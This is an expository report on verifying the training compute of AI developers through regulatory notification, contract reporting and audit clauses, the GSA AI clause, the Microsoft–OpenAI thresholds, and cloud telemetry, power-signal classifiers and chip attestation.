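They recommend that the developer notify the regulator when it commits resources, just before training. By then the developer has run its scaling experiments and can forecast compute with high confidence, but hasn't yet used most of it. It can tell the regulator how many chips it has reserved, the utilisation it expects, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the failure rates it assumes. These details are much more useful than a single total because the regulator can compare each one with what happens later.

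The two-week deadline means that notice can still arrive after training has begun. A developer that commits its chips three days before training and uses the full two weeks will notify on day 11 of the run. In the 30-day example, more than a third of the computation would be done by then. A cloud provider or large customer that wants to know beforehand should require notice before the run starts instead of copying the legal deadline.

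Early notification also makes it harder to argue that a model poses no systemic risk, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer could compare its design with existing models instead. When a company trains a model continuously, there may be no single moment of commitment, so Erben and colleagues would tie notification to the decision to adopt a training plan expected to cross the threshold within a set period.

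A forecast and a final report on the same training run are considerably more useful than a final report alone. The forecast, made when the developer commits resources, ties it to specific numbers before it knows how close to the threshold the run will be. The developer must then explain any difference in the final report, such as a larger dataset or five days lost to faults. If it reports only at the end, it can choose its assumptions after seeing which ones keep the total below 10^25 FLOP.

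### Making the duties continuous by contract

The EU rules give a customer little ongoing information, because developers update their documentation but show it to authorities only on request. A contract can require regular statements. For a model still in training, a quarterly statement could give the total compute to date, the compute added since the last statement, the hardware days for each type of chip and a separate list of the computation the developer excluded. The developer should send a statement even if nothing has changed, because otherwise the customer can't tell an uneventful quarter from a missed report.

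Between statements, the developer should give notice of material changes, and the contract should define "material" in numbers. Counting any 10% rise in the forecast as material would cover the example, where the estimate grew by 14%. But a developer at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the EU threshold with only about 3% more compute, so the definition should also include any change that moves the central estimate, or the top of its range, across a legal threshold. The developer should also give notice of events such as a decision to resume training, a transfer of the model to another company or a formal request from a regulator about compute.

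Some compute reports will turn out to be wrong. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk must notify it again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incorrect or incomplete information. A contract can apply the same rule to every compute report. The correction should show the old figure, the new one and the reason for the difference.

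The reason for a correction matters because the earlier figure may not have been a mistake. A reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, and the Commission may change which computation counts. If it does, the developer should give the total under both the old and the new rules, so that the customer can see whether the model has changed or only the definition. The duty to correct should outlast the contract, and five years would match the Commission's basic period for imposing fines.

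A named officer can certify each report. The Commission's procedural rules require companies to sign documents they send it digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which has the same effect in EU law as a handwritten one. Companies that respond to preliminary findings must also prove that the person submitting the response has authority to act for them. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that companies clearly assign internal responsibility for answers to the AI Office and check them for accuracy. The same preparation would suit contractual reports.

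A certificate is weak if the officer has only signed a figure that someone else supplied. The contract could require the officer to name the records behind the figure and the engineers who prepared it, and to confirm that they asked about excluded runs and work on other clouds. This would make it harder for senior managers to claim later that nobody had told them, and would give an auditor a place to start, but it would still not provide independent evidence.

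The developer should also send the customer copies of what it gives regulators about compute, including its notification, any corrections and its answers to formal requests. The AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict what authorities may pass on, but don't seem to stop a developer from sharing its own filings. The developer may reasonably want to remove trade secrets, but the compute total, the date and the counting method should stay visible. If the details are too sensitive for the customer, an independent reviewer could read the full version and confirm that the customer's copy matches it.

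Most customers buying access on standard terms won't have the leverage to get all of this. They might still get a statement of whether the developer has notified the Commission about the model, and a promise to tell them if that changes. A cloud provider renting out 10,000 chips, or a government buying for several departments, can ask for much more.

Copies of reports make it risky for a developer to give a customer and a regulator different figures, especially when a misleading answer to the regulator can lead to a fine. If the developer gives both the same false figure, the copies will match, and someone will have to inspect the underlying records to discover that the figure is false.

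## What an audit clause allows an auditor to inspect

A customer can check a provider's report against the underlying records only if a law or contract allows it. In a contract, the audit clause gives that permission. A clause that says only "The customer may audit the provider's compliance with this agreement once a year" limits the audit to duties in the agreement. If the agreement contains no duty to report training compute, the provider complies whatever the true figure is, and the auditor has no basis for checking it.

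Suppose a large customer buys access to the model from the earlier example. The developer trained it on 10,000 rented chips for 30 days and reported 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the customer wants someone to verify that figure.

### The subject and the records

An audit clause must first define what the auditor may examine, often as "records relating to the services". The service is access to a model the developer trained before the contract began, so the developer could reasonably argue that its training records don't relate to the service. Safer wording would name the compute reports and the records behind them. Reports on use have the same problem. A right to audit "the customer's use" covers that customer's requests and invoices, but not misuse the provider detected elsewhere or the provider's own internal use of the model.

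Providers have a good reason to resist the opposite extreme, a right to see "all records concerning the model". Training records reveal design choices and methods, and a customer may also be a competitor. A specific list is easier to accept, and for compute it can be fairly short:

- the log showing which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long
- the cloud provider's invoices
- utilisation measurements from the chips, with the number format used
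- the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it processed, including repeats
- the computation the developer excluded from the total, with reasons

These inspections do not require the auditor to hold the weights or read the training data. If the clause gives access only to the developer's final spreadsheet, the auditor can check the multiplication but not the numbers that went into it.

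The developer must also still have the records. If the duty to correct reports lasts five years, the duty to keep the records should last at least as long. The customer should ask before signing whether the training logs still exist, because a retention duty that starts at signing can't recover logs the developer has already deleted. Providers often object to long retention because of storage costs and privacy. Both objections are weaker for compute records than for logs of model use, because compute records are small and needn't contain anyone's prompts.

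### Access to systems and staff

A right to "copies of relevant documents" lets the developer decide which documents are relevant. In the earlier case of the 8,000 rented chips, the developer's list left out 39% of the billed hours. If the developer was hiding a fourth training run, it could leave that run out of the copies too. An auditor who can search the job log can find every job above a certain size and add up the hours. Interviews also matter, because a log may record that chips were busy but not what the job was for.

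The security objections to such access are serious because a login to training systems could help someone steal the weights, and a cloud provider's machines hold other customers' data. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing some material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to hand over. This needs care, because a developer that chooses and runs the AI tool also controls what the auditor learns. For compute records, it is simpler for the auditor to choose the searches and watch the developer's engineer run them.

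The paper also points out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists hired to attack their systems. Trade secrets are therefore a reason to control an auditor's access, but not a very convincing reason to refuse it.

### Notice, frequency and what the auditor may disclose

Providers want advance notice of an audit so that they can vet visitors and free up engineers. But if the notice period is 30 days and a system overwrites its logs every 30 days, the evidence may be gone when the auditor arrives. To prevent this, the clause can require the developer to preserve all relevant records from the day it receives notice.

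A limit of one audit a year also leaves a gap, because a customer that uses its audit in January can't audit a June training run until the following January. The usual remedy is to exempt from the limit any audit that follows a discrepancy or another agreed event.

How long a finding stays useful depends on what the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A verified figure for a completed training run should last much longer, but if a model is trained continuously, each substantial update makes the figure outdated.

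Confidentiality wording can also defeat the purpose of an audit. An auditor allowed to disclose findings only to the two parties might discover that a run crossed 10^25 FLOP and be unable to tell the Commission, so the clause should permit disclosure to regulators. The customer may not need the details. The auditor could confirm that the reported total is within 10% of the total it calculated from the records, without revealing the model's size or the number of tokens. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar, with full reports for boards and sometimes regulators, and redacted ones for outsiders. Under its proposal, the company could also correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

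The choice of auditor and the cost affect an audit's independence and can also prevent the audit altogether. If both sides must agree on the auditor, the provider has a veto unless the clause sets a deadline and a way to break a deadlock. Unlimited charges for the provider's staff time could make the audit unaffordable.

US government contracts already specify who pays for an audit in the reverse case, where a software supplier checks whether an agency has followed its licence. Under the standard terms in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), the supplier pays for any audit it requests. If the audit leads to an extra charge and the agency disputes it, the agency owes nothing until the dispute is over.

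### Companies outside the contract

The cloud provider's record of the hours is the best independent evidence about the example run. But the customer has no contract with the cloud provider and may not know which one the developer used. A right to audit "the developer's records" covers the developer's copies of the invoices, but not the cloud provider's own record.

For the auditor to get further, the developer has to arrange access in its own contract with the cloud provider. Lawyers call this a flow-down, because one party passes an obligation on to its suppliers. Full audit rights over a cloud provider would be hard to obtain and mostly unnecessary here. The developer would only need to authorise the cloud provider to confirm the number of chips and the hours directly to the auditor. If the developer used three clouds, it should authorise all three and state in writing that it used no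 others, though the auditor would still have only the developer's word for that.

### Precedents from data protection and finance

European law already contains two well-developed sets of audit terms. One is the European Commission's 2021 standard contractual clauses, which companies use when they send personal data out of the EU. In the version for hiring a company to process data, the recipient must provide the information needed to show compliance and allow audits at reasonable intervals or when there are signs of non-compliance. The sender can do the audit itself or appoint an independent auditor. Audits may include inspections of the recipient's premises, with reasonable notice where appropriate. The sender may take the recipient's certificates into account when deciding whether to audit.

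These terms are quite strong, but they cover only the processing of personal data under the contract. A hospital that sends patient records to a model provider could use the terms to find out where the records went and who saw them. If the contract prohibited training on the records, the hospital could also check whether the provider had done so. It couldn't use the terms to find out how many chips were used to train the model before it became a customer.

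This limit matters because a customer may mistake the audit right in a data-processing agreement for a general right to inspect the provider. EU data protection law requires audit rights in contracts with companies that process personal data for others, but the customer has broader inspection rights only if another part of the contract grants them.

The second precedent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 30 sets terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. They can copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. Other contract terms and the supplier's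 internal policies must not limit these rights. The supplier must also cooperate fully with inspections.

DORA addresses the objection about other customers' data by letting the parties agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights. This is a better model than a general exemption for confidential information because the supplier must offer something in place of the inspection.

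Even the "unrestricted" rights in Article 30 of DORA are limited by their purpose, which is to let a financial firm monitor how the supplier performs the service. A bank that relies on an AI model to detect fraud could probably investigate outages, security and changes of model. It would find it harder to argue that the compute used to train the model two years earlier was part of the supplier's performance. The bank could copy DORA's access terms into its contract and add compute reports to what they cover.

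The detailed rules under DORA also allow pooled audits, in which several firms that use the same provider organise one audit together. If 40 banks share a provider, one team can visit instead of 40. Pooling suits checks of training compute well because the figure for a model is the same for every customer. It would work less well for invoices, which differ between customers.

Financial firms may also accept certificates or the supplier's own audit reports, but for critical or important functions they can't rely on these alone indefinitely. They must check that the certificate covers the systems they depend on, and must keep the right to conduct their own audit.

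The same conditions would make sense for compute. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used security standard, shows that an outside body has assessed how a company manages information security, but it contains no FLOP figure. A customer that accepts it "in place of inspection" gives up its chance to check the compute report. A useful certificate would identify the model, the reported compute total, the counting rules, the period covered and the records the certifier examined.

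Some customers and researchers may have negotiated deeper access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Other customers therefore have few examples to copy.

### The US government's AI clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, published a draft AI clause in March 2026, revised it in June and issued a final version in September. Comparing the versions shows what a very large customer asked for and what remained after suppliers objected.

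The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let agencies run automated tests on a system at any time, using their own benchmarks, and required the contractor to provide the tools for this. The government didn't have to reveal the tests, so contractors would have found it harder to prepare for them. But testing a finished system gives only a rough indication of its training compute.

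The draft gave the government a limited right to documents. On request, the contractor had to provide "existing commercial documentation or disclosures sufficient to demonstrate compliance". The draft listed examples, ending with any other information the government needed to evaluate the system's performance and risks. An agency could have argued that this included training compute, which the draft didn't mention. The contractor could have replied that no existing commercial document stated the amount of compute and that it had no duty to create one. The draft also gave no right to visit premises or interview staff.

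The clause let the government see more of how the system handled its requests. The contractor had to disclose every AI system it used for the contract. If a system passed requests between models, it had to show which model it chose and why. API customers normally can't check this. Any human access to government data had to appear in a log that the government could see.

The draft made the government the owner of outputs, including logs and metadata (data about each request, such as its time). It excluded technical data that revealed nothing about the government's use, and gave token counts as one example. An agency could therefore own the record of what its staff asked but not the token counts used to calculate its bill.

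The draft required the contractor to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, but it set no minimum for ordinary logs. At the end of the contract, the contractor had to delete government data unless the government instructed otherwise in writing. An agency that planned to audit past use would have needed to give that instruction before the contractor deleted the data. The final clause has a similar deletion duty, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises contractors to settle any conflict between that duty and record-keeping rules in advance.

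The June revision focused on large language models (LLMs), which generate text. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, note that its requirements extended up the supply chain to developers and operators that might have no contract with the government. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) adds that the contractor had to name all these developers and operators within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract set another date. The revision also added a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer could easily invoke such an exception for training records.

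| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Companies beyond the contractor | Contractor answers for any company that provides, operates or licenses the system | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
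| Right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Its narrower reach follows an argument by Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes him and reports that GSA received more than 75 comments. The principle is sensible for protecting data but poorly suited to checking training compute, because the companies with the best records may never touch government data. A developer that licenses its model to another company to host could fall outside the clause, as could the cloud provider that rented out the training chips.

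GSA also removed logs and metadata from the outputs the government owns, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes an audit trail that agencies can still get through an API, with a summary of the steps a system records when it reasons, retrieves documents or acts in several stages. The trail helps an agency review its own use, but it does not cover the provider's other customers or internal use.

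The government kept its right to run automated tests. It can still request some documents about testing methods, as FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports. Neither MeriTalk nor Legal 500 lists a duty to disclose training compute among the clause's requirements.

Documents can take the place of inspecting subcontractors. Legal 500 explains that a contractor may use subcontractors' written statements and existing audit or certification materials to show that it has checked them. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of gaining actual knowledge of it. Requiring actual knowledge gives the contractor little reason to look for violations, and a duty to make reasonable enquiries would give it more.

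GSA can still change the clause. It issued the text as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comments. GSA could add a compute report to the documentation duties during that rulemaking. Requiring an officer to certify the report would be harder, because under the rules Koses published, GSA's acquisition regulation can't require certifications from contractors unless a federal statute permits it.

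### The compute thresholds between Microsoft and OpenAI

At least one major commercial agreement has limited training compute directly. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft could not train models above a certain size under its earlier deal with OpenAI. It says the limit was measured in FLOPS, the number of calculations per second, and calls this a rough approximation of the total computing power used in training.

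A limit on the rate of computation is very different from a limit on the total. The 10,000 chips in the example have a peak rate of about 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second, whether they run for 30 days or 300. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in the first case and 1.0 × 10^26 in the second. An auditor can check a limit on the rate by counting chips and looking up their specifications, but checking a limit on the total also requires the hours run and the utilisation.

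OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft could now pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with others. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI existed, compute thresholds would apply to the models.

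OpenAI gave no number for the thresholds, describing them only as significantly larger than "the size of systems used to train leading models today". "Size" could mean the total computation or the size of the hardware, and the announcement doesn't specify which computation counts.

The announcement also included no method for checking the thresholds. It said an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, but it gave the panel no role in measuring Microsoft's compute. The full contract may contain reporting duties or audit rights that the companies haven't published.

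Compliance would have been difficult to verify because the thresholds restricted the provider, Microsoft, rather than its customer, OpenAI. Microsoft can see how many of its rented chips OpenAI uses, but Microsoft can train models in its own data centres, so OpenAI would have needed access to Microsoft's internal job logs.

It would also have needed to know whether a particular model used its intellectual property, since the thresholds applied only to models that did. An auditor couldn't have determined this from chip-hours and would have had to examine code and research records and talk to the people who built the model, which is far more intrusive than checking a compute total.

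The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep making revenue-share payments to Microsoft through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, subject to a total cap. The announcement mentions neither the compute thresholds nor the expert panel.

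Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, infers from the words about technological progress that the AGI provisions have ended. As recently as February, the companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. His inference is plausible for the payments, which had depended on the panel's decision. It is less certain for the thresholds, which the companies may have dropped or kept with a different end date.

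### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same compute figure can justify very different amounts of confidence, because one auditor might recalculate the total from numbers the developer supplied while another might trace every rented chip. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor had to take on trust.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for the most advanced models generally. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The paper sets this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

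AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors would take less for granted at AAL-3, and less still at AAL-4, where they could rule out deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions.

The paper says auditors should see non-public information, including training processes, model internals, governance records, staff interviews and compute allocation, which is how a company divides its computing power among training runs, research and answering users' requests. Access should increase with the scope of the audit and the level of assurance.

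In an AAL-1 audit of the example run, the auditor might check the developer's calculation and ask for an explanation of the inputs. Allocation records would become especially important at AAL-2, because the auditor could use them to compare the reported run with everything else the developer's chips were doing. The auditor could then see a large block of unexplained hours even if the training report was internally consistent. To rule out deception altogether, the auditor would also need confidence that the developer had no other chips, including chips rented through another company. Allocation records can't provide that because they list only the chips the developer chose to include.

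The paper also warns against judging a whole company from one isolated part. GSA's automated tests have this limitation because they can reveal a fault in the system an agency uses, but not a more capable model that the developer uses only internally. The paper recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with particularly strong requirements in fields such as health and defence.

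A contract could, for instance, require an AAL-2 audit of each annual compute report. It would still need to list the records the auditor may inspect and the companies that must cooperate, because an assurance level describes how much confidence an audit should provide but doesn't oblige a cloud provider to open its logs.

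## Checking training reports against cloud records and chip measurements

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider holds a second set of records that the developer can't easily change. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers keep such records on their largest AI customers, compare them with what the customers report and, where the law requires it, refuse service to customers who break the rules. Much of the later research on verifying training compute builds on their account of what a provider can know.

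### What cloud providers already hold

Heim and colleagues sort the data into five kinds, from the customer's identity to its code.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Names, billing addresses, payment details | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Amount of computation, rough type of job |
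| Measurements of a whole cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Amount of computation, type of job |
| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Amount of computation, type of job |
| The workload itself | Code, data, training settings | No | All of these, plus details such as which dataset the developer used |

In the earlier example of 10,000 H100 chips running for 30 days, the cloud provider's billing records contain the number of chips and the hours. Some providers could also measure utilisation. The number format is harder to establish because it depends on the customer's code.

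The provider normally has no record of the model's parameters or training tokens, so it can't check the architecture-based estimate. But its hardware figures don't come from the developer, so they can show that the developer's estimates are false even when those estimates agree with each other.

### From a bill to a ceiling on one training run

Compute accounting draws on records of hardware, time and use to estimate how much computation a customer or job consumed. For the example run, the provider starts with its allocation records, which show which machines it assigned to the developer and when. At peak speed, those machines could have performed 2.56 × 10^25 operations, as calculated earlier. Heim and colleagues would scale this down by an assumed average utilisation.

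A provider with better data can replace the assumption with measurements. Counters on each chip record how many instructions it executes, and the rate at which data moves in and out of memory also indicates how heavily the chip is being used. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations.

Next, the provider has to work out which machines worked on the same job. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, so network records show which machines could have worked together. If 6,000 of the chips exchanged data with each other all month and the other 4,000 didn't, the largest training run probably used 6,000 chips, which lowers the upper limit on its compute to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

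Each step narrows the range, but the result is only an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run, because even an exact count of operations includes experiments and inference. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce much the same bill as one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but only the larger model would cross the EU threshold.

The ceiling is most useful for ruling customers out. An H100 running constantly at its full 16-bit speed would need about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, or about 1.4 million hours at its 8-bit speed. A customer who rented fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours, roughly 1,950 chips for 30 days, can't have crossed the threshold on that provider's chips. The provider can therefore rule out the vast majority of its customers from their bills alone, without investigating them further. For the few larger customers, it also needs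 some information about how they used the hours.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification is the attempt to tell from outside signals whether a job is training, inference or something else. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with the chips exchanging data in characteristic ways and sending little to the internet. Inference tends to be less regular because it depends on when customers send requests.

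In early research cited by Heim and colleagues, classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into categories) reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. But the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few hardware configurations, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Recognising a model's architecture also isn't quite the same task as recognising training. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a provider relies on the classifier to report customers to a regulator.

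In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Researchers have since begun such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used telemetry, meaning routine hardware measurements. Once a second, they read nine values that Nvidia chips already make available, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Reading these values doesn't noticeably slow the job or expose its code. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Some runs used multiple chips, up to eight at once.

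Their classifier separated training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training jobs and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training jobs. A cloud provider that checked 1,000 non-training jobs a month would wrongly flag about 31. The provider can lower this number by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a job, but it will then miss more training.

The classifier also worked on types of chip it had not been trained on. When trained on eight types, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised jobs run on the ninth. It was much less reliable when trained on only one type, especially when that was a consumer chip and the test was on a data-centre chip. A provider that buys a new generation of chips may therefore not have to retrain the classifier, provided that the original training data covered a variety of chips.

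Disguised training was harder to detect. The researchers tried 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. Accuracy averaged 92%, but fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, where the person disguising the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Once the researchers trained the classifier on examples of a particular disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A cloud provider thus has good reason to keep its classifier secret and update it often. The developer will want some protection against a secret test, so an independent expert could review the classifier for both sides.

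These results come from very small jobs. All the experiments together took about 117 chip-hours, which the example run would use in 42 seconds. The readings also pass through the provider's software, which a cloud customer normally can't alter. But a company that owns its data centre controls everything between the chip and the auditor, and could supply false readings.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power use of one Nvidia H200 chip with a sensor clamped around its power cable, without relying on software. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training is easiest to identify when the chip updates the model's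 weights, because its power use dips briefly.

The researchers then disguised the training in four ways. The classifier caught at least 99% of the cases for three disguises that weren't in its training data, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a run that would normally take 30 days would take between 42 and 98 days, and the developer would pay for the chips throughout. The added cost makes hiding a very large run considerably less attractive, though it won't stop everyone.

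These experiments show that a single chip training a model can be told apart from one answering questions. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, argues that from outside, a data centre training a model looks exactly like one answering questions. That may be closer to the truth for a whole building than for a single chip, since the published tests on real hardware cover at most eight chips at a time.

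### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Both classifiers learn from examples of training and do worse when the training takes an unfamiliar form. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an approach that needs no such examples. The company running the chip declares what it will do, and the auditor records the chip's electric current during that work. Afterwards, a monitor compares the live current with the recordings and flags anything that looks different.

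Kimpson tested this on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The monitor examined five seconds of current at a time and raised an alarm when at least three of five successive checks did not resemble the recordings. On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes within the declared inference.

The monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, so those detections are weaker evidence than the others. In separate recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training that Kimpson had disguised in other ways. Kimpson didn't adapt any of these disguises to the monitor or try the one that had caused the most trouble in the earlier studies.

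The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It raised none during inference, which lasted less than half an hour, so the true false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour.

Even if each chip's monitor raised only one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the auditor of a data centre with 10,000 chips would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run should affect many chips at once, so the auditor could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of them. Kimpson's experiment involved only one chip, so it doesn't show how well that would work. It also used only one model, with 168 million parameters, whereas the model in the example has 100 billion.

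An alarm from this monitor means the chip did undeclared work, which may not have been training. Harmless scientific computing would also set off the alarm, and in Kimpson's test non-AI work kept it on 99.8% of the time. The auditor would have to ask the company for an explanation before drawing a conclusion.

The method depends heavily on the recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which an auditor would notice. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss all 188 training episodes while raising no alarms on declared work. A small amount of training in the recordings could also keep it from detecting training. An auditor who sees no alarms therefore can't assume that the monitor is working.

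### What the contract has to provide

A general right to inspect records isn't enough to get an auditor these measurements, because some will exist only if someone arranges to take them. The developer and the cloud provider need to agree on this before training starts, and the customer who wants the check may have to insist on it.

The developer should consent to telemetry in a written clause that lists the readings, how often the provider takes them, how long it keeps them and who may see them. The clause should also state that the provider may use the readings to verify compute reports, since permission to collect data for maintenance may not include permission to share it with an auditor. Storage isn't much of an obstacle, since nine readings a second from each of 10,000 chips come to about 233 billion values in 30 days, or roughly one terabyte at four bytes per value.

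If the company being checked also controls the data centre, the auditor should install and seal its own sensors. If a cloud provider owns the building, both the provider and the developer must agree to this. External sensors produce far more data than telemetry. At the sampling rate Kimpson used, monitoring 10,000 chips would generate about 10 petabytes in 30 days, so the contract should allow the auditor to process the signal on site and keep only the results.

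Monitoring a random sample of chips would be cheaper. If a hidden run uses 2,000 of the 10,000 chips, the chance that a random sample of 20 includes none of those 2,000 is 0.8^20, or about 1%. This assumes that the sensors work and that the company can't keep the hidden run off the monitored chips. The auditor should therefore be able to choose the chips and change the selection without notice.

For a monitor like Kimpson's, the auditor also needs control over the reference recordings. Someone independent should be present while the chips do the declared work to make sure nothing else is running. The contract should provide for recordings on several days, because in an exploratory check, a monitor that relied on a few minutes of recordings from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. It should also provide for new recordings whenever the developer adds a different kind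 of work. A company that serves dozens of models might find this burdensome, and Kimpson didn't test how the burden would grow with the number of models.

The auditor also needs the right to test the monitor by running known training on the chips at unannounced times. In Kimpson's experiment, a working monitor flagged all of this training and a blinded one flagged only 0.17%. The tests should include difficult examples, because a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss training that looks more like the declared work. If the monitor fails a test, the contract could treat the whole period since the last successful one as unmonitored. Otherwise the company might present weeks without alerts from a broken monitor as evidence that it complied.

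### Signed evidence from the chip

Sensors and classifiers are used to infer what a chip did. With hardware attestation, the chip would produce and sign evidence about its own work, so an auditor could tell where the evidence came from and whether anyone had changed it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could work for compute. The chip creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the auditor. A meter in a protected part of the chip counts operations or clock cycles, and the chip signs the result with its private key. The auditor uses the public key to confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. For the example run, the auditor could add up the signed totals from all 10,000 chips without seeing the code or the training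 data.

Some of this technology already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 chip contains keys that the manufacturer fused into it, and it can prove that it is running approved firmware (the basic software that controls the chip). It also has counters for operations and power. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and a determined owner might be able to interfere with them. Proving which firmware a chip runs also doesn't prove how many operations were used to train a particular model.

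According to the older sources the paper relies on, protected computing on Nvidia's chips didn't yet support jobs that run across several chips. Nvidia had suggested it would add this in a later generation, so newer chips may already support such jobs. The paper also cites an estimate that tamper-resistant compute meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread enough.

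A report can also leave out some of the chips even when the signature on every measurement is genuine, and better chips won't fix this. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want evidence of how the cluster was connected and which chips took part. A contract could require a signed record from every chip on an agreed inventory for every day, including days when the chip did nothing. The auditor would then notice a missing record, but would still miss a chip that was never on the inventory.

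Another idea is to keep a record of training that an auditor can replay. The developer saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. The auditor picks a segment, repeats the computation from one saved copy and checks that the result matches the next. This could verify much more than total compute, but the auditor would need either access to the weights and data or a neutral computer that both sides trust. Researchers are still looking for methods that are secure and efficient enough.

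The ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* show how uneven progress has been.

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Cover one provider at a time and miss privately owned chips |
| Workload classification | Usable now with cooperative customers | Resistance to disguise needs more engineering |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | Providers must coordinate |
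| Power monitoring of a building | Usable now for rough detection | Can't separate AI training from other heavy computing |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
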